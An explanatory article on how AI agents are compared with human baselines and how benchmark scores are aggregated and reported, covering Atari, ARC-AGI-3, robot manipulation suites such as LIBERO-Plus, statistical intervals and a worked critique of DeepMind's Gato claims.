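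Differences between human reference scores can change whether an agent appears to beat the average human. The "average human" score for Asteroids is 36,517 in *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) and 47,389 in *Atari-5*. An agent with 40,000 points would have a human-normalised score of 110% using the first table and 84% using the second (the tables' random scores also differ slightly). Different test conditions may partly explain the gap. For example, some research teams start the agent from positions that a human player has reached instead of from the beginning of the game.

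No single number could represent human play. *The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (2017) collected games from volunteers, whose final scores varied widely because they differed in skill.

The choice of human matters little when comparing two agents on one game, since both scores have the same human score in the denominator. The 2026 Pong paper uses the old reference only to put score differences from 26 games on a common scale. The choice becomes important when someone concludes that an agent plays better than people do.

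### Comparing agents with world records

Toromanoff and colleagues looked up human world records on Twin Galaxies, a website that registers game scores, and found one for 58 of the 61 Atari games they used. On the usual scale, where 100% is human level, the median record was about 4,400%, and Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, had a median of about 200%. With the records as the human reference instead, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games.

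They also proposed longer tests, because agents usually had to stop after 5 or 30 minutes of play, while people had set their records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score grows with time, so a 30-minute limit allows about six times the score of a 5-minute one. The researchers let episodes run for up to 100 hours, unless the agent went five minutes without a reward. Their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, then beat four records and reached a median of 3.1%, meaning that in half of the games it covered at most about 3% of the distance from random play to the record.

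Some of the failures came from the training method. Like DQN, these agents treated any reward above 1 as 1. In Bowling, they therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock down pins one at a time, which earned more clipped reward but fewer points.

A world record is a demanding reference, however, because it is the best of many attempts by many people, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues averaged each agent's score over 100 consecutive episodes. The record holder's own average would presumably be lower than the record. Records are the right standard for a claim that an agent plays better than any human, but an agent that scores 50% of a record may still beat nearly everyone who has played the game.

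DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human score in all 57 games of the standard Atari suite. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) compiled human world records for the same games and argued that agents had not reached superhuman play. The agent in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* had an average human-normalised score of 9,620%, about 96 times the reference human level, but beat only 22 of the 57 records. *Atari Games On Atari 57*, an online leaderboard, lists a later agent, LBC, as beating 24.

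### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

The Atari agents had trained on the games they played. ARC-AGI-3 instead compares people and models on their first encounter with a game. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), is based on how many actions each needs.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. They received no instructions for the games and had one attempt at each, with a prompt to finish after 20 minutes and a hard stop at 30. The foundation paid $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game solved. It discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort. It recorded 2,893 attempts across 414 candidate games, with a median length of 7.4 minutes.

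The human baseline for a level is the upper median of the action counts of everyone who completed it. If four people needed 18, 22, 26 and 35 actions, the baseline is 26, the higher of the middle two. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the agent's number of actions, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a cap of 115%

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The designers square the ratio because they think half credit for twice the actions would be too generous. Squaring also means that stopping a hopeless attempt loses little credit. The foundation ends a level after five times the human median number of actions, when at most about 4% of the credit is left.

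Later levels count more because the first is a tutorial that an agent may solve by luck. Level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Here is a made-up game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (capped) |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 45 | 44% |
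| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is 38%, although the agent completed four of the five levels. A further rule limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 67%, so an agent can't make up for missing the last level by being very fast on the early ones. The benchmark score is the mean over all games.

The foundation's paper gives two different caps on a level's score. Its text limits the score to 115%, as does the formula in Banwait (2026), *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. The foundation's formula limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring, which allows a score of up to 132%. In the example, using the foundation's formula would raise the game's score from 38% to 39%.

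An RHAE score depends on both the levels an agent solves and the number of actions it takes, though it is easy to misread as the share of levels solved. An agent scores 63% if it solves every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matches the baseline in 63% of the games and completes no levels in the others.

### What "fewer actions than the median human" means

In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This figure fits Astra's score of 99.9% with the provider adapter better than its score of 62.7% with the standard harness, because an agent that beat the baseline on 96% of all levels would score above 90%.

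The median human here is the median of those who finished the level. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of ten people completed it, though in many games six or more did. Where only two reached the end, the baseline for the last level is the slower of those two, and the other eight are ignored. A typical participant would have scored zero on such a level, so the baseline is stricter than "median human" suggests. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that a few people solved each one, not that anybody could solve them all.

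On the other hand, the participants had little reason to use fewer actions, since they earned $5 for solving a game however many actions it took. In its standard prompt, the foundation also tells a model only to win. But a developer who knows the scoring rule can train a model to use few actions, and the participants had no comparable preparation.

RHAE doesn't count reasoning, calls to software tools or computing cost, so a model can plan for any length of time, while a person has at most half an hour for the whole game. Astra's runs at medium effort or above cost between $17,332 and $48,090, and the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. A participant who solved all of the roughly nine games in a session earned about $18 to $21 per game, though that leaves out the cost of the test centre. ARC Prize does plot cost next to score on its leaderboard.

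People and models also receive the game in different forms. Banwait had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of the public game ls20, where the human baseline is about 10 actions. When the model received the screen as a table of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When it received a picture instead, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, which would earn between 17% and 69% of the credit. This was a single trial, so the exact figures mean little. The foundation doubts that the format holds models back, because one model with a hand-crafted harness had done very well on a game in the usual format. But that harness let the model write code to process the screens, which may have compensated for the format.

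### Standards for testing people

In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) found that the studies behind some claims that models had outperformed people lacked basic information. For several language benchmarks, the missing details included how many people took the test, how they were recruited and how much their scores varied. In one image classification study, researchers claimed to exceed human performance after a comparison with a single human annotator.

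They recommend giving people and models the same test items, or at least closely matched ones, and accounting for human limits such as fatigue and poor memory. Researchers should also run a pilot to check that participants understand the task, choose people with a suitable level of expertise, exclude members of the research team, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

For a robot that puts a mug on a plate, a matched test would have a person steer the same arm while watching the same camera images. Testing a person using their own hands would show how well whoever needs the task done could do it without a robot, but comparing the robot with that person would mostly measure the difference between a hand and a gripper.

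*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) turns similar advice into a reporting checklist for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge. Developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. Nothing in this list is specific to chemistry or biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole checklist and found that the reports gave many of the details inconsistently and that a few details appeared in none of them.

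A human reference based on a small sample is imprecise. If ten randomly chosen people play a game, a 98% confidence interval for the population median runs from the second-best score to the second-worst. If only five people finish a level, the range from best to worst still has a 6% chance of missing the true median for people who can finish it. AI GameStore had about ten or eleven people per game and ARC-AGI-3 had ten. Averaging over many games removes much of this error from the total score, but showing that a model beat the median human at a single game requires more people.

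Low effort is a harder problem, because it lowers the human score and makes a model look better by comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation removed careless sessions. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) instead uses the 80th-percentile score on each problem as the "human" score, based on 20 attempts per problem from a pool of 517 people recruited online. The researchers reasoned that much of the variation in scores came from effort rather than ability.

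Taking the 80th-percentile human score separately for each problem can produce a reference score higher than any participant's. Suppose five of 20 people solve each problem, but a different five each time. The 80th-percentile score is then a success on every problem, so the reference score is 100%, while a typical participant scores 25%. Publishing the median as well would show readers how much the choice of percentile matters.

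Researchers sometimes assume that people would answer every question correctly, without measuring how they do. Ying, Collins and colleagues gave questions from nine language benchmarks to 117 people, who agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark about recognising supportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that scores 80% on such a test might be above human level, or the answer key might be wrong.

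### Equal practice and unequal preparation

Even a careful comparison with people is open to the objection that they start with decades of relevant experience. A player new to the Atari game River Raid will guess that flying over a fuel tank is useful, whereas Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agents shot the tanks for the immediate points and soon ran out of fuel. Players also expect ladders to lead somewhere and skulls to be dangerous. Giving a person and an untrained network the same two hours with a game equalises only their practice with that game. Cowley and colleagues warn that people's earlier experience can make an algorithm look much worse than it is.

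One option is to design tasks where experience helps less. ARC-AGI-3 limits its games to ideas that people have without schooling, which rules out familiar objects such as fuel tanks and ladders. This can't remove all the benefit of experience, since most adults know that games have levels, that a bar that shrinks with every move probably shows a limit, and that anything that stands out is worth clicking.

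Another view is that the comparison should include everything people and models learned beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and a person's efficiency depends partly on what they already know. AI GameStore likewise gives people and models the same amount of game time without trying to equalise what they learned before.

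The objection was strongest for DQN, which started each game with random weights. Today's models have trained on far more text than anyone could read, including a great deal about games, so unequal preparation may now help explain a model's advantage over a first-time player. RHAE doesn't account for either side's prior training. Astra's low action counts are good evidence that it can now work out these games efficiently, but not that it needed less experience than a person to gain that ability.

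Differences in prior learning hardly matter to someone deciding whether to give a job to a person or a model, because both come with what they have already learned. But they matter a great deal for a claim about how efficiently a model learns, because a developer making that claim would have to count the pretraining data too. Nobody has a good way to measure a person's childhood experience and a web-scale text collection in the same unit.

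## Combining scores over hundreds of tasks

Human-normalised scores put different games on one scale, but a developer with hundreds of tasks still has to reduce those scores to a few numbers. The choice of method can determine which model looks best.

Suppose an agent scores 4,000% of the human reference in one game and 50% in each of nine others. Its mean score is (4,000 + 9 × 50) / 10 = 445%, its median is 50%, and it beats the human reference in one game out of ten. A developer could truthfully use any of these three figures to summarise the agent's performance.

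### One table of scores, several winners

Here is the same agent, A, next to two others. All the scores are made up.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores in ten games | One at 4,000%, nine at 50% | Ten at 90% | Six at 110%, four at 0% |
| Mean | 445% | 90% | 66% |
| Median | 50% | 90% | 110% |
| Interquartile mean | 50% | 90% | 73% |
| Games above 100% | 1 | 0 | 6 |
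| Optimality gap | 45 points | 10 points | 40 points |

A has the best mean, B has the best interquartile mean and optimality gap, and C has the best median and the most games above human level, so each developer can report a measure on which its own system ranks first.

The mean uses every score, but one extreme result can dominate it. A single game supplies 400 of A's 445 points. The median depends only on the middle of the ranking, so extreme scores have little effect on it, but it also doesn't reflect C's complete failure in four games.

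The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. This can hide failure on held-out tasks, so they need a separate summary. If a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts on each of 80 trained tasks and never on 20 held-out ones, its IQM over all 100 tasks is 90%, because all the held-out tasks are in the lowest quarter.

Counting the tasks on which a model scores above a threshold ignores how far each score is from that threshold. If the threshold is 100%, scores of 101% and 4,000% count the same, as do scores of 0% and 99%. Lowering the threshold to 80% raises B's count from zero to ten, because ten of its scores fall between 80% and 100%. DeepMind's headline result for Gato counts the tasks on which it scored above half the expert score.

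The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, here 100%, with no credit for exceeding it. It suits a claim that an agent reaches human level in every game. However, it gives nearly the same value for A, which gets only halfway to the target in nine games, and C, which fails completely in four.

A performance profile avoids choosing one threshold by showing the share of scores above each of them:

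*F*(τ) = number of scores above τ / number of scores

| Share of games above | 0% | 60% | 100% | 200% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Agent B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The curves for these profiles cross, so no agent is better at every threshold. When one curve is never below another and is sometimes above it, the agent with the higher curve will score better on most reasonable summaries. A profile doesn't show which tasks an agent can do. Two agents with identical profiles could succeed at entirely different games, and a reader can't tell trained tasks from held-out ones unless the developer draws a separate curve for each group.

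### What happened when researchers repeated the runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend reporting the interquartile mean (IQM), the optimality gap and performance profiles, always with confidence intervals. Their main concern is that published scores often come from very few complete training runs. Three to ten per task were common, and results can differ considerably between runs.

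"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. The study trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians varied so much that DER may be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked them in the opposite order. A reasonably precise median would take 50 to 100 runs, while the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the scores, needed far fewer.

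The median was also biased with few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 3 percentage points, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 8 points over a competitor.

The researchers then re-examined published results on other benchmarks.

- On 55 Atari games with the usual long training, the ranking of algorithms changed with the summary measure. Two algorithms scored above 5,000% on the game James Bond, which alone adds more than 90 points to a mean over 55 games.
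- On six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones that their developers had claimed to beat.
- On Procgen, the researchers estimated how likely one algorithm is to beat another on a randomly chosen game from the suite. For one claimed improvement the probability was only 40% to 50%, and for a number of others it was 50% to 70%.

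These results don't show that the newer algorithms were worse, only that the evidence for many claimed improvements was weak.

Agarwal and colleagues compute intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program draws runs at random from the recorded ones, putting each back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original experiment. It recomputes the summary from these runs and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This works well with about ten runs per game, but three runs give intervals that are too narrow. Because the program redraws runs but not games, the interval applies only to the games tested and not to games the agent has never played.

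### Ten thousand variants of forty tasks

A long list of tasks can provide much less evidence than its length suggests. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,030 tasks, but all of them are variants of the same 40 LIBERO tasks under changed conditions.

Each original task has about 250 variants, and their outcomes tend to go together. A policy that can't close a particular drawer will probably fail under every kind of lighting. If ρ is the correlation between outcomes on two variants of the same task, *m* the number of variants per task and *n* the total number of variants, the effective number of independent results is roughly

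*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If results on variants of the same task have a modest correlation of 0.1 (a made-up value), the 10,030 variants give about as much information as 390 independent results. Generating ten times as many variants of the same 40 tasks would barely increase that figure, which can't exceed 40 / 0.1 = 400.

### Pooling tasks or averaging by domain

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts on 90 variants of a grid game and in 10% on ten robot tasks. Pooling all the tasks gives 82%, while averaging the two domains gives 50%. In general, if a policy has *s* successes in *n* rollouts in each of *D* domains:

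pooled score = total of *s* / total of *n*

domain average = mean of *s*/*n* over the *D* domains

The pooled score is the chance of success on a rollout picked at random from the whole collection, so domains with more task variants get more weight. The domain average gives every domain equal weight, however few tasks it has. Neither weighting matches the needs of a user whose work is 70% robot tasks, but that user can recalculate the average with their own weights if the developer publishes the domain scores.

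LIBERO-Plus pools results from seven groups of unequal size into one total. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with MemoryVLA++ and others. None of the models had trained on the changed conditions.

| What changes | Variants | SimpleMemVLA | MemoryVLA++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera | 1,599 | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 68.4% | 68.9% |
| Instruction wording | 1,537 | 68.6% | 88.7% |
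| Lighting | 1,142 | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| Background | 1,076 | 96.8% | 90.6% |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 74.2% | 63.5% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Pooled total | 10,030 | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Mean of the seven groups | – | 79.9% | 75.1% |

The pooled totals are lower because the two easiest groups are also the smallest. Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 candidates for each kind of change, then removed those that all or most of their test models could solve, which is probably why those groups are small. Each group's weight in the total therefore depends partly on what a few 2025 models could solve.

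The choice of average matters little in this case. For the 11 models in Fei and colleagues' own results, switching to the mean of the groups changes scores by less than 3 points and does not change the ranking. More importantly, both averages hide the fact that SimpleMemVLA's lead comes mostly from the camera group. On the other six groups pooled together, MemoryVLA++ would lead by about 80% to 79%. Someone whose robot has a fixed camera might reasonably prefer MemoryVLA++ despite its lower overall score.

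Papers also describe the total differently. *LoopVLA* (2026) calls it an average across all dimensions, which seems to mean the mean of the seven group scores. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that they pool all variants. Readers can check which average a paper used if they have the group scores and sizes.

An average can also make an improvement look too small. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) reports an average success rate of 64.0% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. Nearly all of the gain comes from the two kinds of change that make a memorised motion fail. Success rose from 26.8% to 39.3% with objects in new positions, and from 24.8% to 37.1% with new tasks in familiar scenes. Scores for restyled objects and reworded instructions were already around 90% and hardly changed.

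### How much 20 rollouts can show

Even on a single task, a success rate is only an estimate. If a robot puts the mug on the plate in 12 of 20 rollouts, its observed rate is *p̂* = 0.6, but its true rate *p* could be higher or lower.

If the true rate is *p*, the observed rate over *n* independent rollouts has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of the time, it falls within *z* = 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The Wilson interval contains every *p* for which the observed rate would not be surprising in this sense:

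(*p̂* − *p*)² ≤ *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

This is a quadratic inequality in *p*, and the ends of the interval are

*p* = [ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 successes in 20, *z*²/*n* is 0.192. The formula gives (0.696 ± 0.235) / 1.192, or an interval from about 39% to 78%, so the robot might fail more often than it succeeds.

With the same observed rate, the interval narrows to 46%–72% after 50 rollouts and 53%–67% after 200. The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96 estimated standard errors, gives similar results for moderate rates but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 20 successes in 20 rollouts, it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

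### How much four tasks can show

Suppose a developer draws four held-out tasks at random from a large collection, and the policy solves all four. The developer must define "solves" in advance, for example as a true success rate of at least 50%. For simplicity, assume there are enough rollouts to determine whether the policy meets that definition on each task.

Let *q* be the share of tasks in the collection that the policy can solve. The probability of drawing four solvable tasks in a row is *q*⁴. The smallest *q* that this result doesn't rule out at the one-sided 95% level satisfies

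*q*⁴ = 0.05, so *q* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A perfect score on four tasks therefore supports only the claim that the policy solves more than about 47% of such tasks. A perfect score on ten tasks would raise that bound to 74%, and a bound of 90% would require a perfect score on 29. If two of the four tasks are near-copies, such as locking and unlocking the same door, the sample is closer to three independent tasks, and the bound falls to 37%.

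More rollouts on the same four tasks don't help, because the uncertainty comes from the untested tasks. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 rollouts, and the true success rates of tasks have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 30 points. Testing ten tasks 100 times each estimates the mean over the whole collection with a standard error of about 9.6 points. Testing 50 tasks 20 times each reduces the standard error to about 4.4 points.

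The calculation with *q*⁴ is valid only if the tasks were chosen at random. If a policy can solve 100 out of 1,000 tasks, four tasks drawn at random would all be solvable about once in 10,000 draws, but a developer who knows the policy well could pick four solvable tasks every time. Even an honest developer can bias the selection, because people tend to choose tasks that are easy to set up, film well or resemble something that worked before, and nobody knows how these preferences affect the chance of success.

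Results on hand-picked tasks are evidence about those tasks, and one clear success can disprove a claim that a policy never does anything new. To support a claim about a wider range, a developer can publish a list of candidate tasks and then test a random sample of them, which allows a conclusion about the whole list.

### Standard errors for clustered results

The same distinction affects how to calculate a standard error. Yin and colleagues tested SimpleMemVLA on a real robot that had to remember which cover hid which coloured block. It succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, ten on each of six layouts. Treating the trials as independent gives a standard error of 6.4 points.

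Suppose the successes were spread as 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5 over the six layouts. The layout would then seem to make little difference. But 10, 10, 10, 5, 0 and 0 also add up to 35. In that case the policy can handle some layouts and not others, and 60 trials say little about a seventh. (Both splits are made up.)

A clustered standard error takes this into account by treating each layout as one observation. With *k* clusters of equal size:

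clustered standard error = standard deviation of the cluster means / √*k*

For the uneven split, this gives 20 points instead of 6.4. With only six clusters, even the 20-point figure is a rough estimate. The right cluster is the layout for a claim about new layouts and the original task for a claim about new tasks. In the second case, a developer would group all the LIBERO-Plus variants of one LIBERO task.

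### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test tasks

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. If they test many checkpoints and report only the best score, that score will tend to be too high, because it is partly luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested with 50 rollouts, the best score will average about 61%.

Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in published work. The reported results for an algorithm called CURL were the maximum of ten evaluations during training. When they scored the older algorithm DER in the same way, it did far better than CURL's reported results. The results for SUNRISE came from trying eight settings for each game and keeping the best. To imitate this, they gave DER a dummy setting that did nothing and picked the best of eight "versions", which reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent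 improvement.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that if researchers report the best of *N* runs, their method is "train *N* times and keep the best", and a fair test has to repeat that whole procedure several times. This is their reply to the defence that a user would also train several times and keep the best result.

Choosing the best of several versions can affect a comparison even when chance plays little part. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of a training method on LIBERO-Plus with one network. The versions scored 44.6%, 54.2%, 55.6%, 58.6% and 64.5%, and the baseline scored 55.3%. Each score comes from 1,506 rollouts, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread. But the researchers used LIBERO-Plus both to choose the 64.5% version and for the main comparison with other models. The median version would have roughly tied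 with the baseline.

The remedy is to use two sets of held-out tasks. Developers choose the checkpoint and settings using one set, then run the final model once on the other. Choosing them by performance on the training tasks would also keep the test tasks out of the selection, but it may favour a checkpoint that has specialised in the training tasks.

### Many comparisons at once

If a developer compares two equally good policies on 50 tasks and tests each task at the 5% level, there is a 92% chance that at least one task will show a "significant" difference. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so the difference on each task has to be significant at the 0.1% level. This makes real differences harder to detect, so it is better to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the results on individual tasks as exploratory.

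Pairing the rollouts helps when comparing two policies. Yu and colleagues gave each policy the same 1,506 instances, so they could count the ones on which only one of the two succeeded. Instances on which both succeed or both fail don't help to decide which policy is better. In the comparison between the 64.5% version and its baseline, only the new policy succeeded on 45 instances with a changed starting pose, and only the baseline succeeded on 10. With a changed camera, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that chance could easily produce.

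Adding rollouts until a difference becomes significant is another form of multiple testing. Suppose two policies are equally good, and a developer runs a 5% significance test after each of five equal batches of rollouts, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test that allows results to be checked early without this penalty.

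1. The testers fix the acceptable false-alarm rate, say 5%, and the maximum number of trials.
2. They run one trial with each policy and record the two outcomes.
3. A precomputed rule, based on both success counts and the number of trials so far, tells them to stop and declare one policy better, or to continue.
4. If they reach the maximum without enough evidence, they declare no winner.

The rule divides the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm among all the possible stopping points, so the total stays within 5%. In the researchers' experiments, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods. The test assumes that each starting situation is an independent random draw from the same source. It can show which policy is better in situations from that source, but not whether the advantage carries over to other situations.

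### Toyota's study of large behavior models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) LBM Team (2025) trained policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including demonstrations of more than 500 of its own tasks. The team then fine-tuned these policies on individual tasks and compared them with policies trained from scratch on one task each.

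The real-robot trials were blind and in random order, so the person running the robot didn't know which policy was in control. The team ran 50 rollouts for each combination of real task, policy and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. They aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, since two policies are hard to tell apart when both nearly always succeed or nearly always fail.

The plots show a probability distribution for each true success rate instead of a single percentage. The calculation first treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the observed successes and failures. For 12 successes in 20 trials, it gives nearly the same range as the Wilson interval. Letters above the plots show which policies differ significantly, with a shared letter meaning no significant difference.

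On tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned policies were better overall, both in simulation and on real robots, but the evidence for single tasks was often inconclusive. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on three of 16 simulated tasks and worse on one. Under changed conditions, it was better on ten and worse on one. An average would have hidden an informative failure on the task of turning a cup upside down. The fine-tuned policy succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 rollouts, and in 89 of the 200 the robot never left its starting position.

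These results are for tasks the policies were trained on. The team also studied tasks absent from pretraining and found that pretrained policies needed less data to learn them than policies trained from scratch. The team acknowledges that its distributions describe only one trained copy of each policy, so they leave out the randomness of training.

Agarwal and colleagues would object to the letters, because they think significance tests encourage people to treat "not significant" as "no difference". The TRI team reduces this risk by showing the distributions next to the letters. An interval for the difference between two policies would be better still, since it shows both whether they differ and how large the difference could be.

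### What a sound results table contains

This made-up table reports on one robot policy, with 50 rollouts per task.

| Group | Tasks and how the developers chose them | Mean success | 95% interval | What the interval covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution kitchen tasks | 40, all in the training data | 82% | 80% to 84% | These 40 tasks |
| Held-out kitchen tasks | 20, drawn at random from a published list of 2,000 | 41% | 27% to 55% | All tasks on the list |
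| Held-out workshop tasks | 6, picked by hand | 22% | 18% to 27% | These six tasks |

The interval for the randomly drawn tasks is the widest because it includes uncertainty about tasks that the developers didn't test. A pooled score for all 66 tasks would be 64%, mostly because there are more trained tasks than held-out ones, so the table leaves it out.

Several details belong next to such a table:

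- successes and rollouts for every task, with variants grouped under the task they come from, so that readers can use other averages or thresholds;
- the number of separately trained copies of the model, and how much their scores differ;
- the rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the tasks used for it;
- the same results for a baseline, with an interval for the difference;
- the model version, the time limit, and the rules for retries and excluded rollouts.

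The time limit can change a score a great deal. The TRI team found that robots turned a mug upright more often in reality than in simulation. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real rollouts, their success rate fell to about the same level as in simulation. For π0.5, Wu and colleagues report 24.8% on LIBERO-PRO's new tasks, while the LIBERO-PRO paper reports no more than 1%. Without the exact versions and settings, a reader can't tell why the results differ.

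Missing results should be clearly marked. Ma and colleagues print a dash for anything they haven't measured and don't calculate an overall score from incomplete data. An average over only the tasks a developer managed to run could favour a model that wasn't tested on the hard ones.

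## A worked assessment of Gato's 604 tasks

In May 2022, DeepMind announced that Gato, a single network with about 1.2 billion weights, had scored above 50% of the expert score on over 450 of 604 tasks. Later policies have far surpassed Gato, but the claim is still useful for practice because DeepMind published enough detail for readers to check most of it.

Some news reports wrongly presented the result as Gato beating people. ActuIA reported in *Focus on Gato, DeepMind's general purpose agent* that Gato is better than human experts in 450 of the tasks, and Malay Mail (2022) reported that on 450 tasks it "outperforms an expert in more than half of cases". Both confuse reaching half of an expert's score with beating an expert. The Decoder's *Deepmind* was more accurate, reporting about 50% of an expert's performance on over 450 tasks, but 50% was the minimum for a task to count, not the typical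 score. Google DeepMind didn't claim in its web announcement that Gato beat experts or people.

### What the 604 tasks were

Google DeepMind's table of training data lists 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images, which appear to make up the rest of the 604. The datasets can't have contributed to the 450 successes, since the test covered only simulated control tasks. Leaving out the datasets and the real robot raises the share of successes from 75% to 76%.

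| Domain | Tasks | Gato's mean, as % of expert score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DM Lab (first-person 3D levels) | 254 | 91.4 |
| DM Control Suite (moving simulated bodies), from exact physical state | 30 | 63.6 |
| DM Control Suite, from camera images | 28 | 26.3 |
| DM Control Suite, with altered bodies and joints | 52 | – |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9 |
| Atari Extended (other games and game modes) | 28 | 57.8 |
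| BabyAI (written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0 |
| Modular RL (walking bodies with limbs removed) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8 |
| Manipulation Playground (robot arm) | 4 | 83.8 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0 |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0 |
| Block stacking on a real robot; Playroom | 2 | – |

DM Lab alone supplies 43% of the control tasks. Another 110 are versions of the roughly 30 tasks in the DM Control Suite. Gato trained on these once with the exact physical state as input, once with camera images, and twice with properties such as joint stiffness and body size changed, by up to 10% in one version and up to 40% in the other. The 38 Modular RL tasks come from three simulated bodies. These three groups make up two thirds of the 596 control tasks, so the full set provides much less evidence than 596 unrelated tasks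 would.

The DM Lab levels also vary less than one might expect from their number. DeepMind collected data from 255 levels, of which 18 generate a new map for every episode. The other 237 were handmade to test particular skills, such as walking up stairs. In each of these, the map seems to stay almost the same between episodes, while wall colours and lighting change. A policy could do well on such a level by remembering a route.

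DeepMind plotted the successes by domain without printing the counts, but the DM Lab count can be estimated from its mean score of 91.4%. If no level scored above 100%, at least 211 of the 254 levels must have scored above 50% to produce that mean. DM Lab would then account for about half of the 450 successes, and Gato would have passed the 50% threshold on between 57% and 70% of the other simulated tasks.

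### Whose score counts as 100%

Google DeepMind defines the score of each expert, the agent that produced the training data for a task, as its best average over any run of consecutive episodes in those data. If *R*ᵢ is the total reward in episode *i*, *N* the number of episodes and *W* the length of the run, then

expert score = max over *j* of (*R*ⱼ + *R*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *R*ⱼ₊*W*₋₁) / *W*, with *W* = min(1000, 0.1 × *N*)

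The accompanying text describes 1,000 episodes as a minimum, but in the formula it is a maximum. Random play counts as 0%. Suppose an agent recorded 20,000 episodes of a game, averaging 250 points overall and 300 in its best 1,000 consecutive episodes, and random play earns 20. The 300 counts as 100%, so Gato would need (300 + 20) / 2 = 160 points to reach 50%.

Taking the agent's best stretch gives a stricter reference than its ordinary average, but the agent may still be bad at the task. For DM Lab, DeepMind trained one agent on the 18 levels with changing maps and then recorded it on all 255 "without further training", according to the first version of the paper, so the "expert" had never practised on 237 of them. Gato's 91.4% shows that it imitated this agent closely, but DeepMind gives the DM Lab result only as a percentage of the agent's score, so readers can't tell whether the agent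 played those levels well.

In BabyAI, by contrast, the reference is too high. The expert is a program with access to information the policy doesn't get, so even a perfect policy might fall short of 100%.

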